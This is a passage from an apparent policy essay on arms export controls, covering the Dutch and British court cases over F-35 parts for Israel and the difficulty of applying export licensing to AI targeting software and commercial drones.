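In *Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel* (2025), the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled that the appeal judges should not have assessed the risk themselves, because that was the minister's job. But once he had chosen to reassess the licence, he had to apply the criteria in the Arms Trade Treaty and EU rules, and he had not. The court gave him six weeks to redo the reassessment. PAX, one of the claimants, reports in *Crucial victory* that the government then kept the export ban and that no Dutch F-35 parts have gone directly to Israel since February 2024.

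In September 2024 the British government concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law and suspended about 30 export licences. It exempted parts for the worldwide pool of F-35 spares, from which Israel also draws. The Algemeiner's *UK Court Rules Palestinian NGO Can’t Appeal Decision* (2025) reports that the High Court refused to hear a challenge by the Palestinian organisation Al-Haq. The court accepted that the minister had faced a "blunt choice" between the exemption and leaving the F-35 programme.

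The Court of Appeal refused Al-Haq permission to appeal in November 2025, according to the press summary of *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025). It did so partly because the minister had never claimed to apply the normal export guidance when he made the exemption, so there was no misreading of that guidance to correct. Another obstacle was that British judges would not enforce the Arms Trade Treaty because Parliament has not made it part of domestic law, as CAAT, a group that campaigns against the arms trade, explains in *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal*. GLAN's *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* stresses that the judges declined to decide whether the exports were compatible with humanitarian law.

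The government has meanwhile tightened its policy without a court order. By September 2026 it had suspended or refused more than 80 licences, according to *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel* (Prinsley, 2026). *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel* (Eichner, 2026) reports that the F-35 parts remain largely exempt.

Both cases show problems that could arise with weapons that change after sale. The Dutch minister had no duty to reassess the licence, and the treaty only encourages reassessment, so a government that fears the result can avoid it. A licence that lapses whenever the buyer retrains the model would force the government to reassess. The British exemption arose because nobody could easily withhold parts in a common pool from one customer. A seller that sends the same software to a dozen air forces would face a similar difficulty unless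 it had planned from the start to issue a separate version to each buyer.

### Whether rivals will sell anyway

Governments that loosen their rules usually argue that strict rules only send buyers to other sellers. A US official told Reuters that the 2025 policy would make America "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". If a rival offers a similar drone with no conditions, a refusal may protect nobody, and the seller may lose its influence over how the buyer uses the drone.

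This is a better argument against refusing sales than against attaching conditions to them. Buyers want weapons that an enemy cannot steal or corrupt, so secure keys, signed updates and prompt warnings about faults make a drone more attractive. The governments that most need conditions on lawful use are less willing to accept them. A buyer that plans to bomb its own towns will prefer a seller that does not ask how the weapons will be used, whatever advantages a stricter seller offers.

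*Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups* suggests that states might adopt many safeguards for strategic reasons, even if they care little about the law of war. Sellers have such reasons, since their own enemies may get hold of a badly guarded drone. China's new licensing rules also show that a leading exporter sometimes restricts who can buy, though its tighter review of sales to the United States seems motivated more by rivalry than by restraint.

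Agreement among the main exporters would answer the objection best, but it is not close to happening. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026. A smaller group of sellers could still require the same terms in every contract, which would at least stop buyers from playing its members off against each other.

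### Software and commercial parts

The other common objection is that export controls were designed for physical goods. A company can email a trained model without any customs officer seeing it. SIPRI notes that authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics to detect such transfers, and that some companies and researchers may not know they are exporters.

It is also often unclear whether the rules apply. Under the lists that many governments use, software needs a licence if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. Technical information, which could include training data and models, needs one if it is "required" for the item's controlled performance. Anything in the public domain is generally exempt.

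A company that trains a model on public photographs to recognise trucks for a road-toll system probably needs no licence to send it to a foreign arms maker, because nobody designed the model for a weapon. If the company retrains the model on labelled battlefield recordings to pick out one army's trucks, it probably needs one. Governments interpret the same wording differently for cases in between. "Catch-all" rules can cover unlisted items, but for conventional weapons they generally apply only when the destination is under a UN arms embargo.

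Controls on hardware have similar gaps. Under the American rule, officials should review a drone as a possible military item if its maker added even one feature for a military customer that civilian versions lack. A seller might try to avoid this review by shipping an ordinary drone and letting the buyer download the targeting software later. A buyer who wants only an airframe and a camera also has little need for an arms dealer, since the Chinese company DJI alone has had more than two-thirds of the world drone market in recent years.

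One point in favour of export controls, according to SIPRI, is that many arms makers collect and label their own training data, which makes it easier to show that the data or the resulting model was meant for a weapon. SIPRI recommends that governments state which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, and extend the catch-all rules to more high-risk buyers.

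These controls will miss an armed group that builds a drone from shop parts and a downloaded model. They can work better for a state that buys 200 finished drones and then needs years of training, spare parts and updates, because the seller can check the buyer again before each delivery.
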